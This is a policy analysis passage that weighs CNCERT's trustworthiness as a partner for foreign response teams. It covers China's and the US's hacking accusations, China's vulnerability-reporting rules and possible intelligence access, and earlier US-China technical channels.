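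The argument's weak step is inferring a shared attacker from shared addresses. VirusTotal runs many samples on a test computer and records the addresses the computer contacts, including ones that Windows contacts for its own purposes. Public registration records assign two of the five addresses to Microsoft and two to Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. If a test computer contacts such an address in 90% of its runs, two unrelated programs will share it about 81% of the time. CVERC itself noticed that the five addresses were linked to many other attacks, which should have made it question that inference.

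CVERC expanded the argument in July 2024, citing the security company Trellix as well as ThreatMon. Both companies objected. John Fokker, Trellix's head of threat intelligence, said CVERC had used the company's work "to support a false conclusion", according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. CVERC had also misread a third company, Mandiant, which wrote that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon break into a certain type of network appliance. CVERC treated this as contradicting a US warning that the group exploited such devices, although Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself.

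ThreatMon had removed the address list from its report by then. CVERC cited an anonymous source inside the company who blamed pressure from US intelligence. ThreatMon's chief technology officer called the claim "entirely false and baseless" and said the company had removed the indicators because later analysis suggested they might be wrong, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. The Chinese embassy in Washington had sent the July report to a fact-checking site but declined to comment when the site asked about ThreatMon's denial, according to Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024).

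CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) answered the companies in October. CVERC said that citing other people's research is normal, which is true, but the companies were objecting to CVERC's conclusion. CVERC also asked, reasonably, why ThreatMon had deleted the whole page, including the gang's server and cryptocurrency addresses, without explaining the change in the new version. Quentin Hodgson, a researcher at RAND, had suggested that the hidden list might have been left over from an old template. But CVERC's argument would fail even if ThreatMon had lied, because the addresses do not show that Dark Power and Volt Typhoon are the same group.

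The October report's main addition was Marble, a leaked American toolkit for disguising malware, which can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble is evidence that US intelligence could frame another country, but not that it did so here. It also fits this case badly, because CVERC's own April report describes Volt Typhoon as relying on tools already present on its victims' computers, which leaves little malware to insert Chinese text into. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in the October report.

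CVERC did have one fair complaint. Microsoft and the allied agencies published their conclusion in May 2023 without the reasoning that connected the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders had to take it on trust. Officials could also plausibly have used the threat to ask for money, or to defend a US surveillance law that was up for renewal, but that would not show that the threat was invented.

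The claim also needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary accusation of spying. The NSA could have hacked a university in secret with a small team, and doing so is part of its job. Inventing Volt Typhoon would have required the cooperation of Microsoft and of agencies in five countries. Other security companies, including Secureworks and Bitdefender, had also reported the group's attacks, so they would have had to be complicit or fooled.

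China's representative nevertheless repeated the Dark Power claim at a United Nations working group in July 2024, according to Weber. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had acknowledged the attacks on American infrastructure at a secret meeting with US officials in December 2024. If the report is right, their acknowledgment contradicted CVERC's public denial two months earlier.

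## Does accusing another state disqualify an emergency response team as a partner?

The fact that an emergency response team has accused another state is a poor reason to refuse to work with the team. That standard would rule out not only CNCERT but also the American and British national teams, which both sign accusations against China. A partner can learn much more from how well a team supports its accusations. CNCERT does this worse than American agencies, which publish more evidence that others can check, and private companies have confirmed parts of that evidence.

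### Why a partner might keep its distance

If a Malaysian university searched its old logs and found one of the server addresses that CNCERT published in the time centre case, Malaysia's emergency response team would normally tell CNCERT so that the two could compare traces. But CNCERT might then announce that the NSA had also hacked a university in Malaysia. That would draw Malaysia into a dispute with the United States it had not chosen to join, and a team that foresaw this might not share the match.

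The risk is greatest for the United States. If an American team warned CNCERT that a hijacked server in Ohio was attacking Chinese companies, CNCERT could publish the server's address as proof of an American attack.

When a government uses its team's findings in a diplomatic campaign, it also makes those findings hard to retract. If a CNCERT engineer discovered that someone other than the United States had broken into the time centre, the engineer would have to contradict both the MSS and the foreign ministry. Partners therefore have some reason to doubt anything CNCERT tells them that involves the United States.

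These risks are real, but they depend on how a team uses what it receives. A team can publish accusations without using its partners' reports, and no foreign team seems to have complained publicly that CNCERT misused its reports.

### Washington and London do it too

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security. It does the work of a national response team and has no foreign spying role, but it signs accusations alongside the NSA, which describes its mission as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which manages the response to major incidents there, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

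On paper, CNCERT is further from its country's intelligence agencies than the NCSC is, because it answers to an internet regulator. Chinese law may matter more than this formal structure, but a country that cooperates with the NCSC cannot consistently reject CNCERT just because its parent body has political interests or because it has blamed a foreign government.

A better argument for treating them differently is that courts, journalists and private companies can expose a false accusation more easily in the United States or Britain than in China. The American accusations of 2026 give some indication of how well those checks work.

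### Two American accusations

On 26 August 2026, the US government announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) attributed them to QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a private firm in Nanjing, and listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the group's victims. QScan searched systems across the internet for weaknesses and tried to exploit them, drawing on more than 200 ready-made attacks, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026). QTRouter hid the hackers' Chinese origin by passing their traffic through hijacked routers and other devices.

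On 8 October the United States acted against Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. The Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more tools, one for scanning networks and one for phishing. The same day, ten agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the NSA and the NCSC, published a 58-page advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026).

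CNCERT's time centre report of October 2025 makes the fairest comparison, because it is the strongest of CNCERT's accusations.

| | United States, August and October 2026 | CNCERT, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators published | 39 pages in October, plus files that security software can load | A table of control server addresses |
| Evidence withheld | Which part of the Senate the hackers attacked, and who QTFY's private customers were | Malware samples, and the amount of data stolen |
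| Foreign co-signers | Agencies from six other countries in October | None |
| Test in court | Judges authorised the seizures; a defendant in a related case is contesting his charges | None |
| Private confirmation | Lumen and Microsoft, both American | No foreign company |

The difference in indicators matters most to other response teams. A team in Poland could load the October files and start searching its networks the same afternoon. The advisory also lists eight software flaws that the hackers exploited, one of them catalogued in 2014, so defenders know what to fix. CNCERT did not name the phone brand whose messaging flaw let the intruders in. The FBI and NSA also published a technical alert for the August case, according to FOX 13's *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies*.

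Neither side was quick to warn the public. Greig (2026) reports in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* that the FBI had been investigating QTFY's infrastructure since 2018. The FBI may have warned some victims privately, but others waited eight years for the announcement, far longer than CNCERT took to go public about the time centre.

### What the Americans left out

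The FBI supported the August seizures with an affidavit, a sworn statement to a court. In it, the FBI traced addresses used in a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China, and named the MSS and the Chinese military as the platforms' main users. But Greig notes that the affidavit does not specify whether the hackers attacked particular senators or committees, and that the Justice Department did not answer questions about it.

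The FBI also said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government, but did not identify them. If private clients used the same service, an intrusion through QScan was not necessarily the work of the Chinese state, even if the state was the biggest customer.

The October advisory is more careful than CNCERT was when it treated a common way of changing the Windows registry as a sign of the NSA. The advisory acknowledges that the hackers' techniques are not unique to China. It also cautions that the activity does not correspond exactly to the groups that security companies track under names such as Flax Typhoon, according to IntelFusions' *Seven nations expose Chinese firm fueling global email theft* (2026).

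The evidence of a Chinese origin is also stronger than an argument based on office hours. *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers sometimes allowed access to the stolen data only from internet addresses in Xiamen, a city in south-eastern China. An intruder elsewhere could have rented a machine in Xiamen to frame China, but few people would choose to work that way for long. In an earlier case against the same company, the Justice Department described a web application that let customers control a network of hijacked devices. The application was labelled "KRLab", one of the company's public brands.

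### Allies, judges and private companies

The ten agencies that signed the advisory write that their information came from FBI investigations, so their signatures are far from independent confirmations. All six of the other countries are also close partners of the United States. Japan's two signatures may count for a little more than most, because the scanning tool's targets included a Japanese airport and the Japanese police could have had their own evidence.

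Judicial approval is also weaker support for the government's account than it sounds. An American judge needs only probable cause to authorise a seizure and normally hears only from the government. Neither the August nor the October action seems to have come with criminal charges, which would have given a defendant the chance to challenge the evidence.

The case of Xu Zewei is a harder test. Italy extradited Xu, a Chinese citizen, to the United States in April 2026 to face nine charges over intrusions in 2020 and 2021, some of them part of the campaign against Microsoft Exchange servers. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* makes unusually detailed allegations. For example, it alleges that on 19 February 2020 Xu confirmed to an MSS officer that he had broken into a Texas research university, and that three days later the officer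 told him whose mailboxes to open. Xu pleaded not guilty and says the Italian police arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

To convict Xu, prosecutors have to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt while his lawyers look for mistakes. China has not put any of its accusations through a comparable test, and the three alleged NSA agents whom the Harbin police named are very unlikely to appear in a Chinese court. But the United States can only occasionally test its own accusations this way, because most of the accused stay in China. Xu's co-defendant was still at large when Xu arrived in Houston.

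Confirmation by private companies is the strongest of these checks. Lumen, an American network company, tracked the QScan and QTRouter infrastructure for about a year. It saw that networks QScan had examined later communicated through the concealed network, which suggests the hackers had moved from scouting to attempted break-ins. According to Lawfare, Lumen's researchers had also discovered the botnet that US officials later linked to Flax Typhoon. Microsoft had publicly identified Flax Typhoon in 2023, the year before the US government took down that botnet.

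Both companies are American and sell to the US government, so they are not neutral. But they collected their own data and sometimes published before the government did, so they were not just repeating what officials told them.

### Beijing's denial

The day after the August seizures, Lin Jian of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", as Feng reports. The claim that it lacks evidence is wrong, because the Justice Department had unsealed its court documents. Lin did not dispute any specific detail in them, and then accused the NSA over the time centre. Governments routinely deny spying whether or not they did it, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Lin also called for the two countries to handle cyber risks through dialogue as equals, which at least leaves room for technical contact.

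CNCERT itself does not seem to have denied the August accusation, which is to its advantage as a partner. It can observe hijacked machines in China better than the foreign ministry can, so a false denial from CNCERT would harm its credibility much more than one from a diplomat would.

### The UN norm on response teams

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including members from the United States and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under norm 13(k), states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response team or knowingly support others who do. They also should not use their own team for malicious activity abroad. Medics in war have a similar arrangement, in which soldiers may not shoot them and they may not attack soldiers in return.

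The NSA would break the norm by sabotaging CNCERT's incident database, and CNCERT would break it by sending malware in reply to a Malaysian request. But a team can repeatedly accuse a foreign government without breaking the norm, since an accusation does not damage anybody's systems. The norm also does not require a team to stay outside an intelligence agency, so the NCSC can be part of GCHQ without breaking it.

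The norm is hard to apply if CNCERT receives a list of vulnerable foreign machines and passes it to an intelligence service, which then attacks the machines. The victims could argue that China had used its response team for malicious activity, and Beijing could reply that the team had only forwarded a file. The norm's wording does not settle the dispute, and no court is responsible for deciding it.

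The experts also wrote in their 2015 report that accusations against states should be substantiated. This standard applies to CNCERT's publications more directly than norm 13(k) does. CNCERT's January 2025 reports fall well short of it because they rely on working hours as evidence. The allied statement of May 2023 also fell well short, because it blamed China for Volt Typhoon without publishing the reasoning.

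### Separating the technicians from the accusers

Dominioni and Hinkel recommend that governments define in their national cyber policies what a response team is for, and distinguish its neutral functions from the rest of the state's work. They cite a 2021 report in which UN experts urged governments to avoid politicising these teams and to respect their independence. But they advise each team to keep a channel open to its foreign ministry. A diplomat who knows that two teams are working on an urgent case can at least avoid disrupting it.

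An emergency response team often has the best evidence about an attack, so a government's accusations would be less well supported if the team took no part in attribution. A reasonable compromise is for the team to publish the indicators and advice on repairs, and for another body to name the culprit.

Japan did something close to this in October 2026. Its police and its National Cybersecurity Office signed the advisory, but JPCERT/CC, the team that deals with CNCERT, did not, so it can keep sending CNCERT phishing reports without having accused China in its own name. In the Exchange case, the United States took the two steps months apart. CISA and the FBI issued advice to victims on 10 March 2021, and the US government blamed the MSS that July.

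China came close to the same arrangement over the time centre, where the MSS made the accusation and CNCERT supplied the technical analysis, but CNCERT's analysis also named the NSA. CNCERT could have published the same server addresses and malware descriptions without naming anyone, and they would have been just as useful to a foreign team. Leaving out the name would have made the report easier for a neutral country's team to use, though it would not have made CNCERT independent of the CAC.

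### What an accusation adds to each kind of trust

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of trustworthy national teams in large countries put their names to accusations, and 75% of untrustworthy ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so a partner who was 30% confident that a team is trustworthy should still be about 26% confident after learning that it has made an accusation. The partner needs to look at the content of the accusation, and whether it disqualifies the team depends on the kind of trust in question.

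An accusation is mild evidence of a team's competence, but only if it includes technical detail. Following an intruder through dozens of machines takes skill, and CNCERT's reports suggest that it has that skill or can call on people who do.

Accusations are most useful for judging whether a team is truthful, because outsiders can sometimes catch a false one. If 40% of truthful teams and 5% of untruthful ones would publish an accusation that independent laboratories later confirmed, one such accusation would raise a partner's confidence in a team's truthfulness from 30% to about 77%. Independent laboratories have not yet confirmed any of CNCERT's accusations.

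A willingness to correct mistakes is also good evidence of truthfulness, and a partner could easily test it. A foreign engineer could write to CNCERT and ask which of the inconsistent dates in its time centre report is right. A prompt correction would suggest that CNCERT's staff are free to admit errors even in a politically important report. The October advisory has a version history for recording changes, although that does not guarantee it will be used.

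CNCERT's accusations are only weak evidence of whether it keeps information confidential. It left the victims' names out of its January reports, so it can evidently protect a victim from publicity. But partners worry more about a message secretly reaching an intelligence service, and published reports wouldn't show whether that had happened.

CNCERT's accusations against the United States are little evidence either way about its independence (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). An agency under orders would accuse its government's main rival, and an independent one might too if it had found good evidence. The same is true of CISA when it accuses China. CNCERT could show some independence by checking the servers listed in the October advisory and warning a foreign team if it found that one in China was still attacking that team's country.

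## Would information given to CNCERT reach Chinese intelligence?

A foreign team that tells CNCERT about an unrepaired software flaw should assume that Chinese intelligence can read the message. An office of the Ministry of State Security is listed as receiving reports from CNCERT's flaw database, the CNVD, and CNCERT has no obvious way to refuse a request from that ministry. Several studies and incidents suggest that Chinese hackers have exploited flaws that companies reported to the government or that Microsoft shared with Chinese firms, but none of them concerns information that a foreign emergency response team gave CNCERT.

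### From a researcher's desk to the MSS

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued China's rules on reporting software flaws, which took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), sets out what each party must do.

The researcher reports the flaw to the company. As a rule, the researcher may not publish the flaw until the company has dealt with it, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rules also encourage people to file flaws with four government databases, including the CNVD and one that belongs to an evaluation centre within the MSS.

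The company then has two days to report the flaw to MIIT. The report must give the product's model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Regulators can fine a company that refuses to comply up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. MIIT passes the report to CNCERT and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security.

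Finally, CNCERT shares information about software flaws through the CNVD with "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found that these organisations include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau.

Accounts differ on who must report flaws within two days. Duan and Xie list this duty only for makers, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, extends it to companies that run networks. Regulators seem to prefer the broader reading. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba did not make.

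### Where a foreign report would join the path

If the Malaysian team found the router flaw and told CNCERT, its report would enter this path near the end. CNCERT would presumably contact the maker, which would have two days to report the flaw to MIIT, and MIIT would officially report it back to CNCERT. A restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label on the original message would not release the maker from its duty to report. The maker would have the same duty if the Malaysians wrote to it directly, so telling CNCERT about a flaw in a Chinese product adds little to the risk.

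If the flaw were in an American firewall instead, the Malaysians could tell the American maker and say nothing to CNCERT until a fix was ready. The maker might itself still report the flaw in China, since Cary and Del Rosso found that some foreign companies comply with China's rules on reporting flaws. One such company told them it received no information in return about flaws others had found in its products.

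It is unclear whether CNCERT puts foreign teams' reports into the CNVD. Cary and Del Rosso could not determine what role CNCERT's international partners play in the database. When they asked CNCERT for comment, it referred them to its press releases.

Because China bans sending unpublished flaws abroad, a foreign team could also send CNCERT unrepaired flaws for years and receive none in return. The ban covers organisations that collect flaws and has no exception for foreign response teams. It may not bind a state body such as CNCERT, but a cautious engineer there would want permission before sending a flaw abroad.

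### Access and use

Cary and Del Rosso identified who has access from the 2021 rules, the CNVD's charter and CNCERT's own lists. Besides the MSS office, the recipients include Beijing Topsec, an army contractor that investigators connected to the hacking of the US insurer Anthem, and a university centre in Shanghai that researches both attack and defence. Another recipient is the security company Qi An Xin, which owns 13% of the hacking contractor i-Soon, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

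Information given to CNCERT could still reach the MSS even if the MSS office were removed from the list. CNCERT graded 26 supporting companies in its 2020 annual report, and 17 of them also supported the MSS's vulnerability database, the CNNVD. Companies in the top tier of the CNNVD's support programme must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical.

Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored CNVD reports. They did not show that any recipient had used one in an attack. Their assumption is sensible for an intelligence service, but it is an inference from motive. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* presented this inference as fact, stating that the study "makes clear" that state-sponsored hackers receive the information.

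One of the study's findings could weaken its conclusion. The CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not telling manufacturers about flaws, so no fixes appeared and the CNVD had nothing it could publish. Alternatively, MIIT may not have been passing the flaws to CNCERT, which had moved from MIIT to the CAC in 2018. Cary and Del Rosso also suspect a turf dispute between agencies. If MIIT was withholding reports from CNCERT, less was reaching the MSS through CNCERT than the rules imply.

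The CNVD also does a great deal of ordinary defensive work. Its bulletin for one week in November 2024 records 420 new flaws. CNCERT's regional branches checked and dealt with 1,176 cases at important local organisations, and the CNVD reported 22 cases involving ministries' systems to a higher national body. The bulletin classes 310 of the flaws as zero-days, which normally means that no fix is available. However, its examples are in website software that would rarely interest a spy.

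### Late entries in the MSS database

The oldest statistical evidence concerns the CNNVD, a Chinese database of security flaws. Security Affairs, a news site, cites academic research for the claim that the MSS runs the centre that operates the database, and notes that the centre's director identified himself as an MSS official. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (November 2017) compared the CNNVD with the US national database on 17,940 flaws. The CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average to publish a flaw, against 33 for the US database.

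The analysts then identified 268 flaws that the US database had published within six days but the CNNVD had taken more than four weeks to publish. Severe flaws made up 43% of these, compared with about a third of all flaws. The CNNVD took 57 days to publish one of them, a Microsoft Office flaw, and during that time a suspected Chinese group was using it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The CNNVD published two minor flaws from the same batch three weeks sooner.

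But the delay did not give the hackers secret knowledge of the flaw, because Microsoft had already released a fix and the US database had listed the flaw the next day. A late entry could only harm people who relied on the CNNVD, most of them in China or nearby. The study is decent evidence that the MSS reviewed severe flaws before publishing them, but not that the ministry used flaws it had received in confidence, since the flaws it examined were already public.

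Recorded Future's most striking figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The CNNVD normally published first 43% of the time, but it did so for only one of 32 flaws that Chinese hacking groups' malware exploited. The analysts put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in ten million. However, hackers favour severe flaws, and the US database publishes those fastest. This makes a large difference, as the analysts' own comparison group shows. The CNNVD was first with only two of 13 flaws that the NSA-linked Equation Group exploited.

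Together the two groups contain 45 flaws, and the CNNVD was first with three. If it had treated both groups alike, the chance that no more than one of those three would fall among the 32 Chinese cases is:

[C(13,3) + 32 × C(13,2)] / C(45,3) = (286 + 2,496) / 14,190 ≈ 20%

Here C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws from *n*. A gap this large could easily be luck.

Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that when the analysts looked again in February 2018, somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries, by 57 days on average, which hid the delays. The analysts found no changes in the other entries they checked. They saw no logical explanation except an attempt to hide the ministry's review process, but managers embarrassed by a foreign report about their slowness might have done the same. Either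 way, whoever ran the database falsified its records. Nobody seems to have reported anything similar at the CNVD.

### More attacks through unknown flaws

In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were exploiting more zero-days, and judged the 2021 rules a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears of Chinese stockpiling had "likely been realised". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) stated without qualification that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government.

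If the rules were supplying hackers with software flaws, one would expect an increase after they took effect. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the increase could also have come from Chinese groups hiring more researchers or from Microsoft getting better at detecting their attacks. China had also stopped its researchers from attending foreign hacking contests in 2017, which kept knowledge of many flaws inside the country before the rules existed. Cary and Del Rosso concede that such a short period does not establish a trend, although they later count the increase as evidence for their conclusion.

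A foreign company that reports flaws to MIIT could run a better test. It knows when it reported each flaw and when it released the fix, so it could check how often Chinese groups exploited a flaw between those dates. No company seems to have published such an analysis.

Some evidence suggests that hackers regard the government as a source of information about flaws. The Wire China reports that in leaked chat logs, i-Soon executives discussed whether they could get details of a flaw from the Ministry of Public Security. That ministry and CNCERT receive MIIT's filings at the same time. The discussion does not show that the executives got the details.

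### A day ahead of Microsoft's fix

Microsoft gives about 100 security companies early notice of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers. At least 19 of these companies were Chinese in 2025, and The Wire China found that 12 of them also supported the MSS's database. According to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft sent notices about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft first saw hackers trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released a fix. The attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups, and Beijing denied involvement.

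The timing suggests a leak, but not very strongly. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a contest in Berlin in mid-May, and details could have got out then. If the hackers had been equally likely to start on any day between the contest and the fix, the chance of their starting after the first notice would have been about 27% (14 days out of 52). They could also have guessed the deadline, because Microsoft normally releases fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, which was 8 July.

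A leak also cannot explain the whole campaign. Anyone could study Microsoft's first fix once the company released it, and ProPublica reported that hackers found a way around it. ProPublica had also reported on Microsoft's use of support staff in China, who are another conceivable source.

Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). It nevertheless changed what it gives partners in countries that make companies report flaws to the government. Instead of sample code that demonstrates a flaw, they now get a general written description when the fix comes out. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues that this decision "appears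 to confirm" that Beijing was sending the notices to hackers. But Microsoft could reasonably have restricted access because a leak was likely, even if it had not found one.

The firmest case dates from 2012, when Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese security company, for breaking a confidentiality agreement and disclosing information about a serious Windows flaw. Microsoft also suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking before the Exchange attacks of 2021. These cases are good reasons to be careful about sharing details of flaws with Chinese companies, some of which also receive them from the CNVD. They do not show that CNCERT leaked anything, but the lack of a known leak is only mildly reassuring because a sender could seldom detect one.

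Some specialists still saw value in keeping Chinese partners. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that their membership helps Americans see what China can do, although he wanted much closer oversight. Cutting them off also leaves their customers in China less protected, and a foreign response team would do the same by telling CNCERT nothing.

### A request CNCERT could not mention

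Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation that FDD quotes. It also requires them to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work. The article covers both CNCERT and its engineers. An engineer who gave a Malaysian file to the MSS could therefore be breaking the law by telling the Malaysians.

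Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Those who read it narrowly point out that Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with law" and that Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. In 2018, lawyers for Huawei told American regulators that Chinese law did not let the government force the company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of statutes matters little if no court will hold the security agencies to it.

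That dispute is mainly about private companies, especially those with offices abroad, and matters less for CNCERT, which belongs to the state. The MSS would probably not need to cite Article 7, because officials at the CAC could order CNCERT to hand over a file. But this power does not show how often anyone uses it, and most of the incidents CNCERT handles would be useless to an intelligence officer.

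### Washington and Brussels

The United States also keeps some software flaws secret to use for spying. Another paper from the Atlantic Council recommends changes so that the country can "retain a steady supply of offensive cyber capabilities". When a US agency finds or buys an unknown flaw, officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. The White House published the rules for this review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017. The NSA provides its secretariat. Agreements with foreign governments or companies can restrict what agencies disclose.

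The process has not prevented serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited one Windows flaw for about five years before the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool it used. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the leaked tool in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals.

So a Malaysian team that sent an unrepaired flaw to CISA would also be giving it to a government that employs hackers. But the American reporting system is voluntary, as Cary and Del Rosso explain, so US intelligence agencies have to find or buy many of the flaws they use. Chinese agencies find and buy flaws too, but they can also draw on the reports that companies are required to file. China also hasn't published any procedure for deciding whether to repair a flaw or exploit it.

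The European Union also requires companies to report flaws. Under the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a manufacturer will have 24 hours to tell a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. This duty is due to start in September 2026. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected that government agencies would gain a running list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. They asked lawmakers to ban the use of these reports for intelligence or attacks.

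Their objection is much like the one Western analysts make to China's rules, and it deserves the same weight in both cases. But the European duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while the Chinese one also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are far more useful to an intelligence service.

### What a partner could afford to send

A foreign team can decide what to send CNCERT by assuming that the MSS will read every message and asking what the ministry would gain. It then does not have to settle whether CNCERT leaks.

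| Information sent to CNCERT | What Chinese intelligence could do with it | Would a leak destroy its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a phishing page | Almost nothing | No |
| Flaw with a published fix | Attack people who have not installed the fix, as it could anyway | No |
| Control server of an ordinary criminal | Very little | Only if the criminal hears of it |
| Control server of a suspected Chinese state group | Warn the group, which would move | Yes, within hours |
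| List of machines an intruder has entered | Break into the same machines | Yes, until the owners secure them |
| Unrepaired flaw | Attack anyone who uses the product | Yes, until a fix is out and installed |
| Method the sender used to detect a spy | Teach its own hackers to avoid it | Yes, perhaps for years |

A software flaw becomes much safer to share once the software's maker releases a fix. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between the report of a flaw and its fix in 2018 and 2019. A team that waited that long before telling CNCERT would usually lose little and avoid most of the risk.

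Waiting is harder to justify if criminals are already using the flaw against Chinese hospitals. The team could then tell CNCERT which product to disconnect or which feature to switch off, without sharing the code that triggers the flaw. A skilled reader might still work out the flaw from that advice, but doing so would take time, and the hospitals could act on the advice the same day.

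## How did earlier technical channels between the United States and its rivals fare?

The United States has tried several technical channels with China and Russia, and the ones with China worked better for routine incidents than for serious ones. CNCERT and the American national team exchanged reports of ordinary incidents in the early 2010s, apparently without much trouble. China suspended an official working group in 2014, after the United States indicted five Chinese officers, and its replacement was slow to start. The links the United States and Russia agreed on in 2013 were better designed, but neither government seems to have published figures on how much they were used.

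### Thirty-two complaints in four months

The American national team at the time was US-CERT, an office of the Department of Homeland Security. In June 2013 CNCERT's director, Huang Chengqing, described CNCERT's dealings with US-CERT in unusual detail in an interview for China Daily's *China is victim of hacking attacks* (2013). He said CNCERT had received 227 complaints from abroad between January and April, of which 32, about eight a month, came from US-CERT.

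Huang said that CNCERT had dealt promptly with all 32 except some reports of attempted attacks, which came with too little evidence. In the English version of the interview, he also said that CNCERT sent feedback on every case, but in the Chinese version he said this only of the cases it handled. US-CERT does not seem to have published its own count.

CNCERT had good reason to want American help in return. In the first five months of 2013, it counted 4,062 servers in the United States that controlled 2.91 million hijacked computers in China, more than half of all the Chinese computers under foreign control. Huang did not say how many of these servers CNCERT had reported to US-CERT.

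Huang did complain about one case that the Americans had not raised with CNCERT. The Washington Post had just reported that Chinese hackers had stolen the designs of more than 20 American weapons systems, and Huang asked, "why not let us know?" An American official could have answered that telling CNCERT might have alerted the hackers, and that CNCERT could hardly have ordered the Chinese army to stop.

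Another of Huang's cases suggests that staying silent also has drawbacks. In March 2013 South Korea suspected Chinese hackers of paralysing the networks of several broadcasters and banks, and asked CNCERT for help. The two sides found that the suspicious internet address fell within a Chinese range but that a South Korean bank was using it internally. If Huang's account is right, contact between technicians showed that a piece of evidence against China was false.

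Huang also said that CNCERT had "mountains of data" to accuse the United States, but that blaming a government would be technically irresponsible because hackers can easily hide their location. CNCERT's January 2025 reports did not meet that standard, since they blamed the United States largely on the basis of the attackers' working hours.

In July 2013, the two governments tried to strengthen contact between CNCERT and US-CERT. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) records a decision to hold consultations between the teams. Neither team seems to have published an account of any such consultation.

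### Fifty meetings about spam

CNCERT's people had already worked with Americans on fighting spam. *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) sets out what 34 Chinese and American experts agreed after about 50 meetings. The EastWest Institute, a non-profit that tries to prevent conflict, convened the experts together with the Internet Society of China. CNCERT was not formally a party, but Zhou Yonglin, who led the Chinese experts, also headed its operations department. The meetings were "Track 2" diplomacy, in which private experts talk and then brief their governments without representing them.

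Spam suited the purpose well because it made up about 90% of all email and often carried malware, and because neither government had any reason to protect the senders. The experts, who included engineers from Google, AT&T, Tencent and China Telecom, agreed on 46 voluntary practices. For example, email companies would use each other's spam complaints across borders, and governments and companies would consider agreements to shut down the sources of spam. The group also proposed a permanent forum for network operators.

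At the meetings, the Chinese experts complained that some American anti-spam organisations were biased against Chinese internet addresses and did not explain their decisions. The Americans were surprised that the Chinese did not want the government to take the lead.

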